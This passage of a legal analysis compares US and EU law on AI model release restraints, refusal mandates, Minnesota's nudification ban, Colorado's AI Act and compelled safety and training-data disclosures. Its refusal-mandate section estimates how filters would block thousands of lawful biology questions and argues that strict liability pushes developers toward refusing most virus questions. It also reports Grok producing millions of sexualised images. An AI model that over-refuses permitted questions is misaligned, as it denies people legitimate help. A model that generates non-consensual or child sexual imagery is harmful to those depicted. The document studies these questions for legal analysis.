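The EU's AI Act avoids most of this by not requiring approval before release. The developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but it can release the model before any official has looked at it. The main protection against a dangerous release is therefore the developer's own testing and risk reduction, backed by fines.

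Under Article 93, the Commission can, where "necessary and appropriate", request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can first open a "structured dialogue" and make any commitments the developer offers binding. The power has applied only since August 2026, so there is no case law on it. Article 93 requires an evaluation showing "serious and substantiated concern" before a request to reduce risk, but it sets no separate threshold for withdrawal. A developer would argue that proportionality requires at least as much evidence for withdrawal, because it is the more drastic measure.

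| Protection for the developer | US licence that meets *Freedman* | US letter of 12 June 2026 | EU request under Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance to respond | In court, before any lasting ban | None before it took effect | At least 10 working days, except in urgent cases |
| Time limit on the restraint | Short and fixed | None | None |
| Who must justify it | The government | The company had to seek a licence | The Commission |
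| Court review | Prompt, and the government must seek it | Only if someone sues | Only if someone sues |

A developer facing an Article 93 request would get written reasons and usually a hearing, which Anthropic did not. But to challenge the request, it would have to sue in the EU's General Court, where a case can take years. The request would stay in force unless the court suspended it, and the developer would have to show urgency and a risk of serious and irreparable harm to get a suspension. *Freedman* would protect a company better, but only if a US judge first accepted that the First Amendment covers the model and that the licence depends on content. If the developer loses on those points, it may have little more than the statutory arguments in Legion's case.

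A proportionality court would have had several grounds for striking down the June letter. It might have found that the letter was not "provided by law", because a company relying on Commerce's published advice could not have foreseen it. *Spycatcher* would have helped Anthropic at the necessity stage, if other public models really could do the same things. The new filter also suggests that a less restrictive measure was available, although officials could reply that Anthropic built the filter only after the letter arrived.

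The closest European equivalent to the letter would come from a member state rather than the Commission, because the AI Act leaves national security to the member states. Under the EU's dual-use rules, a national authority can inform an exporter that an unlisted item needs a licence because it may have a military use in a country under an arms embargo. A government could try to apply that power to a hosted model. Article 93's procedures would then not apply, and the developer would depend on national courts, where it could invoke Article 10 and the EU Charter.

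## Bans on dangerous outputs and duties to make models refuse

Blocking a model's release keeps its harmless answers from the public along with the dangerous ones. A legislature can be more selective by banning particular outputs, or by requiring developers to build models that refuse to produce them. But the same answer can help a poisoner or a toxicologist. Criminal law usually distinguishes the two cases by what the person who supplied the information knew or intended, a test that is much harder to apply to a chatbot.

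### Crime instructions in US law

The best-known US rule on dangerous speech comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, invited a television crew to a rally and threatened "revengeance" against the government. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction and limited the incitement category to advocacy of imminent lawbreaking that is likely to occur.

The *Brandenburg* test suits a speaker stirring up a crowd, but it fits instructions badly because they need not urge anyone to act, and a reader may follow them a year later. If *Brandenburg* were the only exception, the state could not punish someone who taught a friend to make a bomb, knowing the friend planned to use one next spring. Courts avoid that result by treating such help as aiding a crime.

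In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court applied this idea to a published book. A hired killer had murdered three people after reading a manual for contract killers, and the victims' families sued its publisher, Paladin. The court held that the First Amendment did not bar the suit. To get a quick ruling, Paladin had taken the unusual step of conceding, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended criminals to use the book. The judges thought a jury could have inferred this anyway from the book's content and marketing. The parties settled before trial.

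Congress wrote a similar distinction into section 842(p) of the federal criminal code in 1999. The section makes it a crime to teach or distribute information about making explosives or weapons of mass destruction if the speaker intends the information to be used for a violent federal crime, or gives it to a particular person knowing that this person plans such a crime. Someone who publishes a chemistry textbook without that intent or knowledge does not violate the section, even if a terrorist buys a copy.

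Eugene Volokh, in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), doubts that liability should depend so heavily on intent. Juries have to guess at intent, so cautious publishers may drop lawful material, and a manual is just as useful to a murderer if its publisher only wanted to make money. Volokh would let the state punish such speech when someone gives it to a few people they know are likely to use it for crime, or when it has almost no lawful use. He would also allow punishment of speech that could cause extraordinarily serious harm, such as a plague, even if it has lawful uses. Courts have not adopted this scheme, but the exception for extraordinary harm would matter most for AI because it doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind.

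### Who has the intent when a model answers

A model is not a person under criminal law, so prosecutors cannot charge it with criminal intent. The user may well have that intent, but section 842(p) punishes the person who teaches, and the user is only asking. That leaves the developer as the possible defendant, and it knows that some of its users are probably planning crimes but usually doesn't know which users.

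General knowledge of this kind is unlikely to be enough. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack sued platforms that the group had used for recruitment. The Supreme Court held unanimously that knowing terrorists were among their users and failing to remove them did not amount to aiding the attack. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Court read a federal ban on encouraging illegal immigration as covering only purposeful help.

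A developer would be more exposed to liability if its monitoring flagged a user's plan and staff let the conversations continue. Someone who removes the refusals from an open-weight model and advertises it to criminals would be in much the same position as Paladin. Neither example covers an ordinary company whose model gives a dangerous answer that no one there sees. To hold that company liable, a legislature has to require something less than criminal intent.

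### Instruction offences in Europe

European laws already require less, although they too mostly miss the developer.

| Law | Whom it covers | State of mind | Research and journalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 842(p), US | People who teach or distribute weapons information | Intent that it serve a violent crime, or knowledge of the recipient's plan | No separate defence |
| Section 58, UK Terrorism Act 2000 | People who collect, possess or view online information useful to a terrorist | Knowledge of what kind of information it is | Both count as a "reasonable excuse" |
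| Section 91, German Criminal Code | People who supply instructions for serious violence against the state, or obtain them to commit it | Intent; those who obtain instructions must also plan the violence | Exempt, along with art and teaching |
| EU terrorist content regulation (2021) | Platforms that host users' public posts | None; they must obey a removal order within an hour | Outside the definition of terrorist content |

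Section 58 is the broadest of these offences, because it punishes people who only read. In 2009, the House of Lords decided that a prisoner who had collected bomb-making information to annoy the staff had no reasonable excuse. The judges limited the offence to information that by its nature calls for an explanation, so a street map doesn't count even if a bomber would find it useful. The Strasbourg court rejected a challenge to section 58 in *Jobe v. United Kingdom* (2011) without a full hearing, in part because the reasonable-excuse defence keeps the offence proportionate. A US court would almost certainly strike down a law that punished reading without any criminal purpose.

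A British user who asks a chatbot for such information and saves the answer could commit this offence. The company probably would not, unless a prosecutor could show that someone there knew what the answer contained. German law also requires that a person supply the instructions in circumstances likely to encourage the violence, which is easier to show for an extremist forum than for a general-purpose assistant. German criminal law also punishes individuals, not companies, and no individual chose the answer. The EU regulation applies only once a user posts the answer publicly.

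The research and journalism defences are also harder to apply to AI. A journalist can explain to a police officer or a judge why she had a document, but a model has to answer or refuse within seconds, and anyone can type that they are a journalist. A legal duty to refuse therefore requires developers to decide in advance, for all users, a question that courts would decide case by case after the fact.

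### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota's law against software that turns ordinary photographs into fake nudes goes further than any of these laws because it makes the company liable without proof of intent. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* forbids anyone who controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" an image of an identifiable person. To nudify an image is to add an intimate body part that the original did not show, realistically enough that a reasonable viewer would believe it is the person's own. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and the people depicted can sue for up to three times their losses. The law exempts tools that require real technical skill, so it does not cover traditional photo editing.

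The law applies regardless of whether the person depicted consented, or whether the company knew about the image or tried to prevent it. In an interview on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026), the legal scholar Jeff Kosseff called this "basically strict liability" and asked whether it would discourage use of the whole technology. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) points out that "intimate part" includes the inner thigh. A woman who asked Grok to replace her sundress with a bikini in her own photo could therefore put xAI in breach.

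Minnesota's ban on AI nudification addressed a serious problem. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes an estimate that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Lawmakers passed the ban by a final vote of 197 to 1. According to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026), xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, and the US Justice Department filed in its support. The company argued that the law was an overbroad, content-based ban on speech.

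In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office mainly replies that the state is regulating conduct, namely whether a tool may have a certain feature. It cites the Third Circuit's ruling on gun files. It also argues that only xAI's users have any free speech interest in the images, and that xAI cannot assert their rights because its own rules forbid users to nudify real people. If a court accepted both points, xAI could not raise a free speech objection. The judge in *Garcia*, by contrast, let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive output.

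The state has a stronger argument that much of what the law covers is unprotected, including obscenity and sexual images of children. But it also lists "revenge porn" as unprotected, citing *State v. Casillas* (2020), which doesn't support that claim. In *Casillas*, Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld the state's revenge porn law under strict scrutiny, which it would not have needed for unprotected speech. That law survived because it required intent and lack of consent and exempted material such as journalism. xAI notes that the new law has none of these limits. The ACLU of Minnesota supported an earlier version of the new law but opposed the final one, according to Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026).

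Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary restraining order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September. He reasoned that xAI would have sued sooner if it feared irreparable harm, and that the balance of harms and the public interest favoured the state "steeply". He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed the injunction ruling the same day. On 2 October, the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during the appeal (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). Its one-sentence order gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026)), so it is weak evidence of how the judges will rule on the First Amendment.

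### What a company must know before it is liable

Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, thinks the appeal may settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable. The main precedent, *Smith v. California*, requires a bookseller to have some knowledge of a book's contents, but the Supreme Court deliberately did not say how much. Later cases required different states of mind for different kinds of speech. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Court required at least recklessness to convict someone of making threats.

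Minnesota cannot successfully defend its law just by showing that most nudified images are unprotected, because the rule in *Smith* is meant to protect the lawful material that a seller would also stop selling for fear of liability. xAI makes the same argument about lawful edits, saying the penalties would force it to restrict Grok's image-editing features. Techdirt found no sign that xAI had announced any restrictions when the law took effect.

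Minnesota could argue that an AI company is unlike a bookseller. A bookseller cannot read every book in stock, but xAI's own software makes each image, and xAI can test that software and add filters. This is a good reason to expect more of xAI than of a bookseller, but it supports a duty of care better than strict liability. No filter is perfect, and a company that missed only ten images could owe $5 million no matter how hard it had tried to block them. The statute could survive if "allow a user" meant "knowingly allow a user", and the federal judges could ask Minnesota's Supreme Court whether it does. Without a reading like that, the law will probably fail. A new version that required lack of consent and at least recklessness would have a much better chance.

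The European Convention has no fixed rule like *Smith*. In *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015), the Strasbourg court accepted that a news site was liable for threats and hate speech in its readers' comments, although it had removed them on the day it received a complaint. The court considered that the site was a large commercial business and had to pay only €320. A year later, the court found a violation when Hungarian courts held websites liable for comments that were merely offensive. A proportionality court would therefore not reject Minnesota's law just because it imposes strict liability. It would also weigh the victims' right to private life, which states have a duty to protect. But the size of the penalty and the lack of any consent rule would count heavily against the law.

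### Colorado and the claim that training is speech

Colorado's AI Act drew a different objection, that a duty to prevent harm can force a company to change what its model says. The 2024 statute required developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. xAI sued in April 2026, claiming that it would have to alter Grok's training, system prompts and outputs to match the state's positions on contested subjects (Baker Botts, *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, 2026). In its complaint, xAI described the Act as an effort to embed those views "into the very fabric of AI systems" (quoted in Mealey's, *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*, 2026).

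xAI relied on *Moody* and on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create sites for same-sex weddings. It argued that developing a model is an "expressive act" (JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026)). The comparison with the web designer is weak when a bank uses a model to score loan applications, because discrimination law already applies to human loan officers and nobody treats their refusals as protected opinions. The comparison is more persuasive for a general chatbot, because a company worried about liability might well adjust how the chatbot discusses race.

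No court has ruled on the argument. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April, focusing on equal protection (LawFuel). Three days later, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement until two weeks after a ruling on an injunction (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*). xAI had agreed not to request that injunction until the attorney general finished writing rules (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). In May, Colorado replaced the Act with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* suggests that the change may make xAI's claims moot. The case was still open in October, with a hearing on the new rules due on the 26th (Mills 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

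If judges accepted that training is expressive, developers could also use that argument against refusal mandates, since a company usually has to train a model to refuse. Their case would be weaker in one respect, because declining to explain how to spread a disease does not commit anyone to a view on a contested subject. The mandate would therefore be content-based but would not favour a viewpoint.

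### The European duty to reduce risk

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks but lets them choose how, and the Act does not list questions that a model must refuse. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The possible measures it lists include filtering a model's inputs and outputs and training the model to refuse certain requests.

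A company that signs the Code can use it to show compliance with the Act, while other companies have to show that their own methods are adequate. The Act therefore encourages developers to make models refuse without strictly requiring it, and one wrong answer does not in itself break the law. This is closer to the reasonable care that Colorado required than to Minnesota's liability for each image.

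Europe has chosen a more direct rule for nudification. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to ban AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material under the AI Act, with companies due to comply by 2 December. The Parliament's negotiating position exempted systems with effective safety measures against such images. A ban with that exemption would include a consent rule and protection for companies that police misuse, two of the limits that xAI says Minnesota's law lacks.

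The closest European precedent for mandatory refusals is about copyright. A 2019 directive makes large upload platforms liable for infringing videos and music unless they make best efforts to keep out works that rights holders have identified. Poland asked the EU Court of Justice to annul this rule, arguing that platforms could comply only by filtering everything before it appeared. In *Poland v. Parliament and Council* (C-401/19, 2022), the court agreed that large platforms would have to use automatic filters and that this limited free expression. It upheld the rule because the directive also protects lawful uploads:

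- Platforms must not block lawful content, and a filter that cannot adequately distinguish it from unlawful content would violate the directive.
- Users may upload quotations, criticism and parody.
- Platforms act on information from rights holders. They do not have to block material if they would need to make their own independent assessment of whether it is lawful.
- Users can complain about a wrongful block, and a human must review the complaint.

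The AI Act gives users no comparable protection when a model wrongly refuses to answer. That matters less while developers choose their own safeguards, but a court would notice the lack of protection if a law required models to refuse.

### A refusal mandate for biological weapons

A law against AI help with biological weapons could follow Minnesota's strict approach and fine the developer for every answer that gave substantial help in making or spreading a deadly pathogen. It could instead follow Colorado's approach and impose a duty of care, which would require the developer to train the model to refuse, test whether users can get around the refusals, and fix the failures it finds. A duty of care could also let verified researchers get fuller answers.

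Both versions would also block some lawful questions. If a model receives a million biology questions a day and ten come from would-be attackers, a filter that blocks 90 per cent of the attackers' questions and 1 per cent of the rest would stop nine dangerous questions and about 10,000 lawful ones. Even a filter that blocked a tenth as many lawful questions would stop about 1,000 a day. Most of those users would lose little, perhaps a few minutes with a textbook, but a hospital laboratory in the middle of an outbreak could lose much more.

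The developer has a reason to make the model refuse even more harmless questions, because it is fined for dangerous answers but not for unnecessary refusals. If the fine for each dangerous answer is large enough, the developer's safest policy is to have the model refuse most questions about viruses. In *Smith v. California*, the Supreme Court struck down strict liability for booksellers who stocked obscene books because it would lead them to restrict lawful books too. If the First Amendment covers the model's output, strict liability for dangerous answers would probably fail in a US court for the same reason.

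The duty of care has a better chance of surviving, though the state would first argue that it is ordinary product safety regulation. If that failed, *Brandenburg* and section 842(p) would do little to help the state, because the model urges nobody to act and the developer intends no attack. The judge would apply strict scrutiny because the rule is content-based. Nobody would dispute that preventing a plague is a compelling interest. The developer would argue that the state could instead require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and that libraries and foreign open-weight models offer similar information. The state could reply that screening may miss an order, and that a second barrier is worth having when one failure could kill thousands of people. The duty may be one of the rare content-based laws that survive strict scrutiny, especially if judges accept something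 like Volokh's exception for extraordinary harm, but its survival would also depend on evidence that models add to the danger.

A proportionality court would probably uphold the duty of care too, but it would look more closely at the refusals. The developer would cite the Polish case and ask how its filter should recognise an unlawful question. Copyright filters compare uploads with files that rights holders have supplied, while a biology filter has to judge what a question means and what someone could do with the answer. The state could narrow that judgement by giving developers an expert list of pathogens and techniques. But a detailed public list might help attackers, and if the list were secret, developers could argue that the restriction was not "provided by law". A short public statute with confidential technical guidance might be acceptable if judges could see the guidance.

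The court would also want people to have a quick way to challenge a refusal, and researchers outside large institutions to have access. A US legislature could not simply copy the duty to let lawful content through. Under *Moody*, the First Amendment protects at least some of a company's choices about what to leave out, so an order to answer every lawful question might lead to a second First Amendment claim. It would be safer to exempt developers from penalties when they answer a verified researcher in good faith, which would encourage them to answer without requiring it.

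## Duties to publish safety information

A legislature can require a developer to publish information about a model without restricting the model's answers or its release. Customers, journalists and officials then decide what to do with the information. Groups defending AB 2013, California's training data law, call disclosure the "lightest touch" form of AI regulation, according to S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). US courts may still review a disclosure requirement more strictly than a more burdensome rule, because the state is telling a company what to say.

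### Three standards for compelled disclosure

A law that requires a company to say something specific faces strict scrutiny unless the state can show that the speech is commercial. Adverts and offers of sale are clearly commercial speech. For other speech, judges consider whether it refers to a product and whether the speaker has an economic motive, but Sokhansanj and Arnold find that courts disagree about how broad the category is.

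Courts normally review restrictions on commercial speech under the intermediate test from *Central Hudson* (1980). New York had banned an electricity company from running adverts that encouraged people to use power. The Supreme Court held that when commercial speech is accurate and concerns something lawful, the state must show that it has a substantial interest, that the law directly advances that interest, and that the law restricts no more speech than the interest requires. New York failed on the last point because its ban also covered adverts for energy-saving equipment.

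*Zauderer* (1985) provides a much more lenient test. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised for clients injured by a contraceptive device and promised that they would owe no legal fees if they lost. He didn't mention that they might still owe court costs, and the Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission. It reasoned that a business has little constitutional interest in withholding accurate facts from its customers. A state can therefore require a disclosure that is "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to the state's interest, and not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Courts uphold most of the disclosure laws they review under this test.

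Courts disagree about which disclosure laws qualify for the more lenient *Zauderer* test. Many have applied it to any required factual statement about a product, including cigarette warnings and country-of-origin labels on meat. Some judges would limit it to correcting misleading adverts, as in *Zauderer* itself. Other courts avoid the question by applying the stricter *Central Hudson* test first, since a law that passes it would also pass *Zauderer*.

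### *NIFLA* and the Ninth Circuit's 2024 rulings

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court enforced *Zauderer*'s requirement that a compelled disclosure be "uncontroversial". California had ordered licensed crisis-pregnancy centres, which oppose abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions and other services. Although the notice was accurate, the Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The majority said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual disclosures about commercial products. It did not explain how to tell whether a fact is controversial.

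The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has struggled with that question. In 2019 it upheld a city rule requiring shops to warn customers about radio-frequency radiation from phones carried in a pocket. Scientists disagreed about the danger, but the warning did not force retailers to take sides in a heated political argument. Later panels rejected cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and for the weedkiller glyphosate, because they considered a scientific dispute enough to make a warning controversial.

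In two 2024 rulings, the Ninth Circuit went further and held that the required reports were not commercial speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated content in categories the state had chosen, such as hate speech and misinformation. The panel suggested that California could require platforms to publish their existing policies, but it objected to making them take positions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court blocked a requirement that online services assess whether their products might expose children to harmful content and say how they would reduce the risk. The judges thought this made businesses give opinions about other people's speech.

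The requirement to produce child-risk assessments failed in court even though the assessments went to the attorney general on request and not to the public. The Ninth Circuit has since made requirements to report to officials easier to defend. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (Koh and Bea, 2025), it upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report pricing information. According to Part of the Appeal's *What you don't know can hurt you*, after *Stolfi* a duty to report to government faces strict scrutiny only if it requires a political or ideological statement.

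X also sued over a New York law that makes platforms report how they deal with hate speech and disinformation. A trial judge dismissed the suit in August 2026, but the dismissal does not bind judges elsewhere.

### *xAI v. Bonta*

AB 2013 applies to generative AI that Californians can use, whether free or paid, if the developer released it in 2022 or later. It has no exemption for small companies or for open weights. The developer's summary must address twelve topics, which include:

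- who supplied or owns the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- how many data points they contain, which can be a range, and of what types
- whether they include personal information or material protected by copyright, trademark or patent
- how the developer cleaned the data, and why
- when the data was collected, and whether some of it was synthetic
- how the datasets serve the model's purpose

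The statute sets no penalty of its own. Sokhansanj expects California's attorney general to enforce it through the state's general law on unfair competition.

xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and posted a short summary the next day, which it said revealed no trade secrets. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that California questioned xAI's right to sue at all. Judge Bernal disagreed, partly because the state would not rule out enforcing the law against the company.

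Bernal began with strict scrutiny because AB 2013 makes companies speak directly to the public. He then found that the summaries are probably commercial speech because they help people compare models, even though they advertise nothing. For example, a doctor's office might want to know whether a developer trained a model on medical data, which isn't a political question. xAI argued that the law's real purpose was to expose biased datasets and so influence models' output. Bernal replied that the language about bias came from a trade union federation that supported the bill, and that the statute doesn't mention bias.

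Of the two commercial speech tests, xAI pointed to *Zauderer* and California defended the law under *Central Hudson*, the reverse of what one might expect. Bernal was inclined to think the summaries were factual and uncontroversial, but he noted that the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising, and he chose *Central Hudson*. In the passages that The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, he wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from a summary. He also warned that consumer curiosity alone is usually too weak an interest, and that evidence might yet show that the law requires more than necessary.

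xAI's separate claim, that California was taking its trade secrets without compensation, failed for lack of detail. The company had not said that its datasets or cleaning methods differed from its competitors'. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals". This claim could still improve with better evidence, since AB 2013 covers models that companies released before it existed, when they had more reason to expect confidentiality.

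xAI's challenge to California's AI training transparency law is the first constitutional challenge to a state AI transparency law to reach a federal appeals court, according to Swift (2026). xAI compares the summary of training data that the law requires to the formula for Coca-Cola, while the law's supporters compare it to an ingredients label. xAI wants strict scrutiny, and California and its allies now ask for something close to rational-basis review. At the argument on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, Popular AI reports. Companies must comply with the law while they wait for a decision.

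The generality of the published summaries weakens both sides' arguments. OpenAI's summary, for instance, lists broad sources such as public material, partners, users and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. If that much detail satisfies the law, xAI can hardly argue that compliance would reveal a trade secret, but California has to explain what a customer learns from the summary. If the state insists on more detail, the summaries become more useful, but the trade secret claim gets stronger. Bernal could not resolve this without knowing how much detail the law requires, which is also the question behind xAI's vagueness claim.

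Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. The lawyers and campaigners it quotes think xAI will probably lose. They also think that even the *Central Hudson* test gives companies enough chance of winning to make lawsuits worth bringing.

### Emissions figures and climate-risk reports

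Nine days before the xAI argument, a different Ninth Circuit panel decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, which may matter more for AI safety laws than AB 2013 does. Business groups had challenged two California climate statutes. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. The court estimated that SB 253 covers 1,971 companies and SB 261 covers 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

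The majority let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It treated the reported figures as commercial speech because investors can use them to judge a company's prospects. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the court's remark that they "function like product warnings in capital markets". Under intermediate scrutiny, the state could also rely on studies in which mandatory reporting had cut emissions by about 7 to 8 per cent. The judges did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied.

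California was less successful in defending its requirement that companies report emissions by their suppliers and customers. The majority held that a company's description of other people's conduct is not commercial speech, and that the requirement probably fails strict scrutiny. Companies would often have to use industry averages, so the figures might not be accurate enough to justify requiring companies to disclose them.

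The climate-risk reports also probably fail. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that SB 261 requires companies to predict legislation, lawsuits and reputational damage, and to say how climate change should affect their strategy. The majority saw these as subjective judgements on a politically contested subject. It thought California could encourage voluntary reports or regulate emissions directly instead.

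The ruling is preliminary, one of the three judges dissented in part, and a larger panel could rehear the case. Unless that happens, the judges in xAI's case have to follow the ruling. On balance it helps California, because dataset summaries describe a company's own product and contain no predictions. xAI can reply that California had studies to support the emissions figures and needs similar evidence for dataset summaries.

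### California, New York and Illinois, duty by duty

A safety report for a frontier model can resemble an emissions figure or a climate-risk report, depending on what the law requires. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires both kinds of disclosure. Its broadest duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar and take effect in January 2027.

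| Duty | Law | Facts or judgements | Who receives it | Risk in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic details of each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses | SB 53 | Facts | Public | Low |
| Safety framework | All three | The company's own policy, on topics the state lists | Public | Moderate |
| Summary of each new model's catastrophic-risk assessment | SB 53 | Mostly judgements | Public | High |
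| Summary of risks from models the company uses internally | SB 53 | Mostly judgements | California's emergency services office | Moderate |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | SB 53 (15 days), RAISE (72 hours) | Mostly facts | Officials | Low |
| Registration | RAISE | Facts | Officials | Low |
| Annual independent audit, from 2028 | SB 315 | An auditor's judgements | Auditor first | Low for access, higher for publishing the findings |

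The requirement to publish a safety framework should survive if judges see the framework as an existing policy, which *X Corp.* suggested a state can make companies disclose. Most leading developers had written frameworks before any law required them. But SB 53 also lists what the framework must discuss, including how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and decides whether its precautions are adequate. A developer could argue that this repeats the fault in *X Corp.*, where the state chose the categories. The comparison is fairly weak, because a company can describe its thresholds for help with biological weapons without taking a side in party politics. The comparison is stronger for loss of human control over AI, since some researchers think that danger is overstated and may resent having to write as if it were real.

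The risk summaries are the part of SB 53 most open to a First Amendment challenge. The statute defines "catastrophic risk" roughly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Judging whether a model poses such a risk means predicting how strangers will behave, much like forecasting climate lawsuits. The summaries may not be commercial speech either. In both Bernal's ruling and the climate case, the information helped someone on the other side of a transaction. A safety summary partly does that, because a bank choosing a model cares whether the model could be used to attack it, but the main audience is people who might die in an attack and are not customers.

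California's best reply is that these summaries report test results. "The model completed four of ten simulated intrusions" is a fact about the company's own product, more like an emissions figure than a forecast. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements, so a legally safer statute would require the tests, the results and the precautions, but not the company's conclusion. However, most readers cannot tell whether four intrusions out of ten is alarming, so they need somebody's judgement, and the developer usually knows most.

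If strict scrutiny applied, the climate ruling could expose California to challenges whether it required disclosure or regulated models directly. The majority treated direct regulation of emissions as less restrictive than compelled reporting because it burdens no one's speech. A developer could similarly argue that the state should regulate dangerous models directly. If the state did so, developers would probably attack the rule as a prior restraint or a limit on outputs. Judges could avoid this problem by refusing to count a rule about model safety as a "less restrictive" option if the same companies would call it censorship.

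Duties to report to officials are safer under *Stolfi*. An incident report mostly records what happened, although the company must decide whether an event was serious enough to report. Summaries of risks from internal use require more judgement, but calling a model's hacking skills dangerous is hardly ideological. SB 53 also lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish, which weakens any claim that the state is taking their property.

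Illinois regulates conduct when it requires a company to let an auditor inspect its records, and the same is true of bank inspections. If the company must also publish the auditor's conclusions under its own name, it can object that the law makes it express someone else's opinion.

*Stolfi* and the climate ruling bind only courts in the Ninth Circuit. A challenge to RAISE would go to the Second Circuit, which in 2001 applied *Zauderer* to labels on products containing mercury, even though nobody had been deceived. Illinois is in the Seventh Circuit, which in 2006 struck down a state rule requiring shops to put an "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games, because the sticker expressed a subjective opinion about the game. The Second Circuit could therefore uphold a duty to publish a safety summary that the Seventh Circuit might strike down.

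### The AI Act's disclosure duties

Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models hand their technical documentation to regulators only on request, but they must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content. The European Commission's template for that summary is more specific than AB 2013. Among other things, a developer must list the top 10 per cent of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by the volume of text taken from each, though smaller companies can list fewer.

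Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report incidents to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice also send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Officials must keep confidential information secret.

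Europe therefore requires more information about training data than California does, and has companies send most judgements about catastrophic risk to regulators first. A company that dislikes making such judgements in public has less reason to object, but outside researchers also see less. Under US case law, the European arrangement would be easier to defend than SB 53's public summaries.

### Why free speech claims against disclosure are rare in Europe

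EU law protects commercial expression but allows limits on it. In *Neptune Distribution* (C-157/14, 2015), a French mineral water company wanted to describe its water as low in sodium, arguing that most of the sodium came from bicarbonate rather than table salt. EU rules count all sodium. The Court of Justice accepted that the rules limited freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but upheld them because even an accurate claim can mislead shoppers about their health. In *Philip Morris Brands* (C-547/14, 2016), the Court upheld a ban on certain claims on tobacco packaging, including some that were true. It reasoned that the companies could still communicate in other ways, which left the essence of the right intact, and that protecting health justified the limit.

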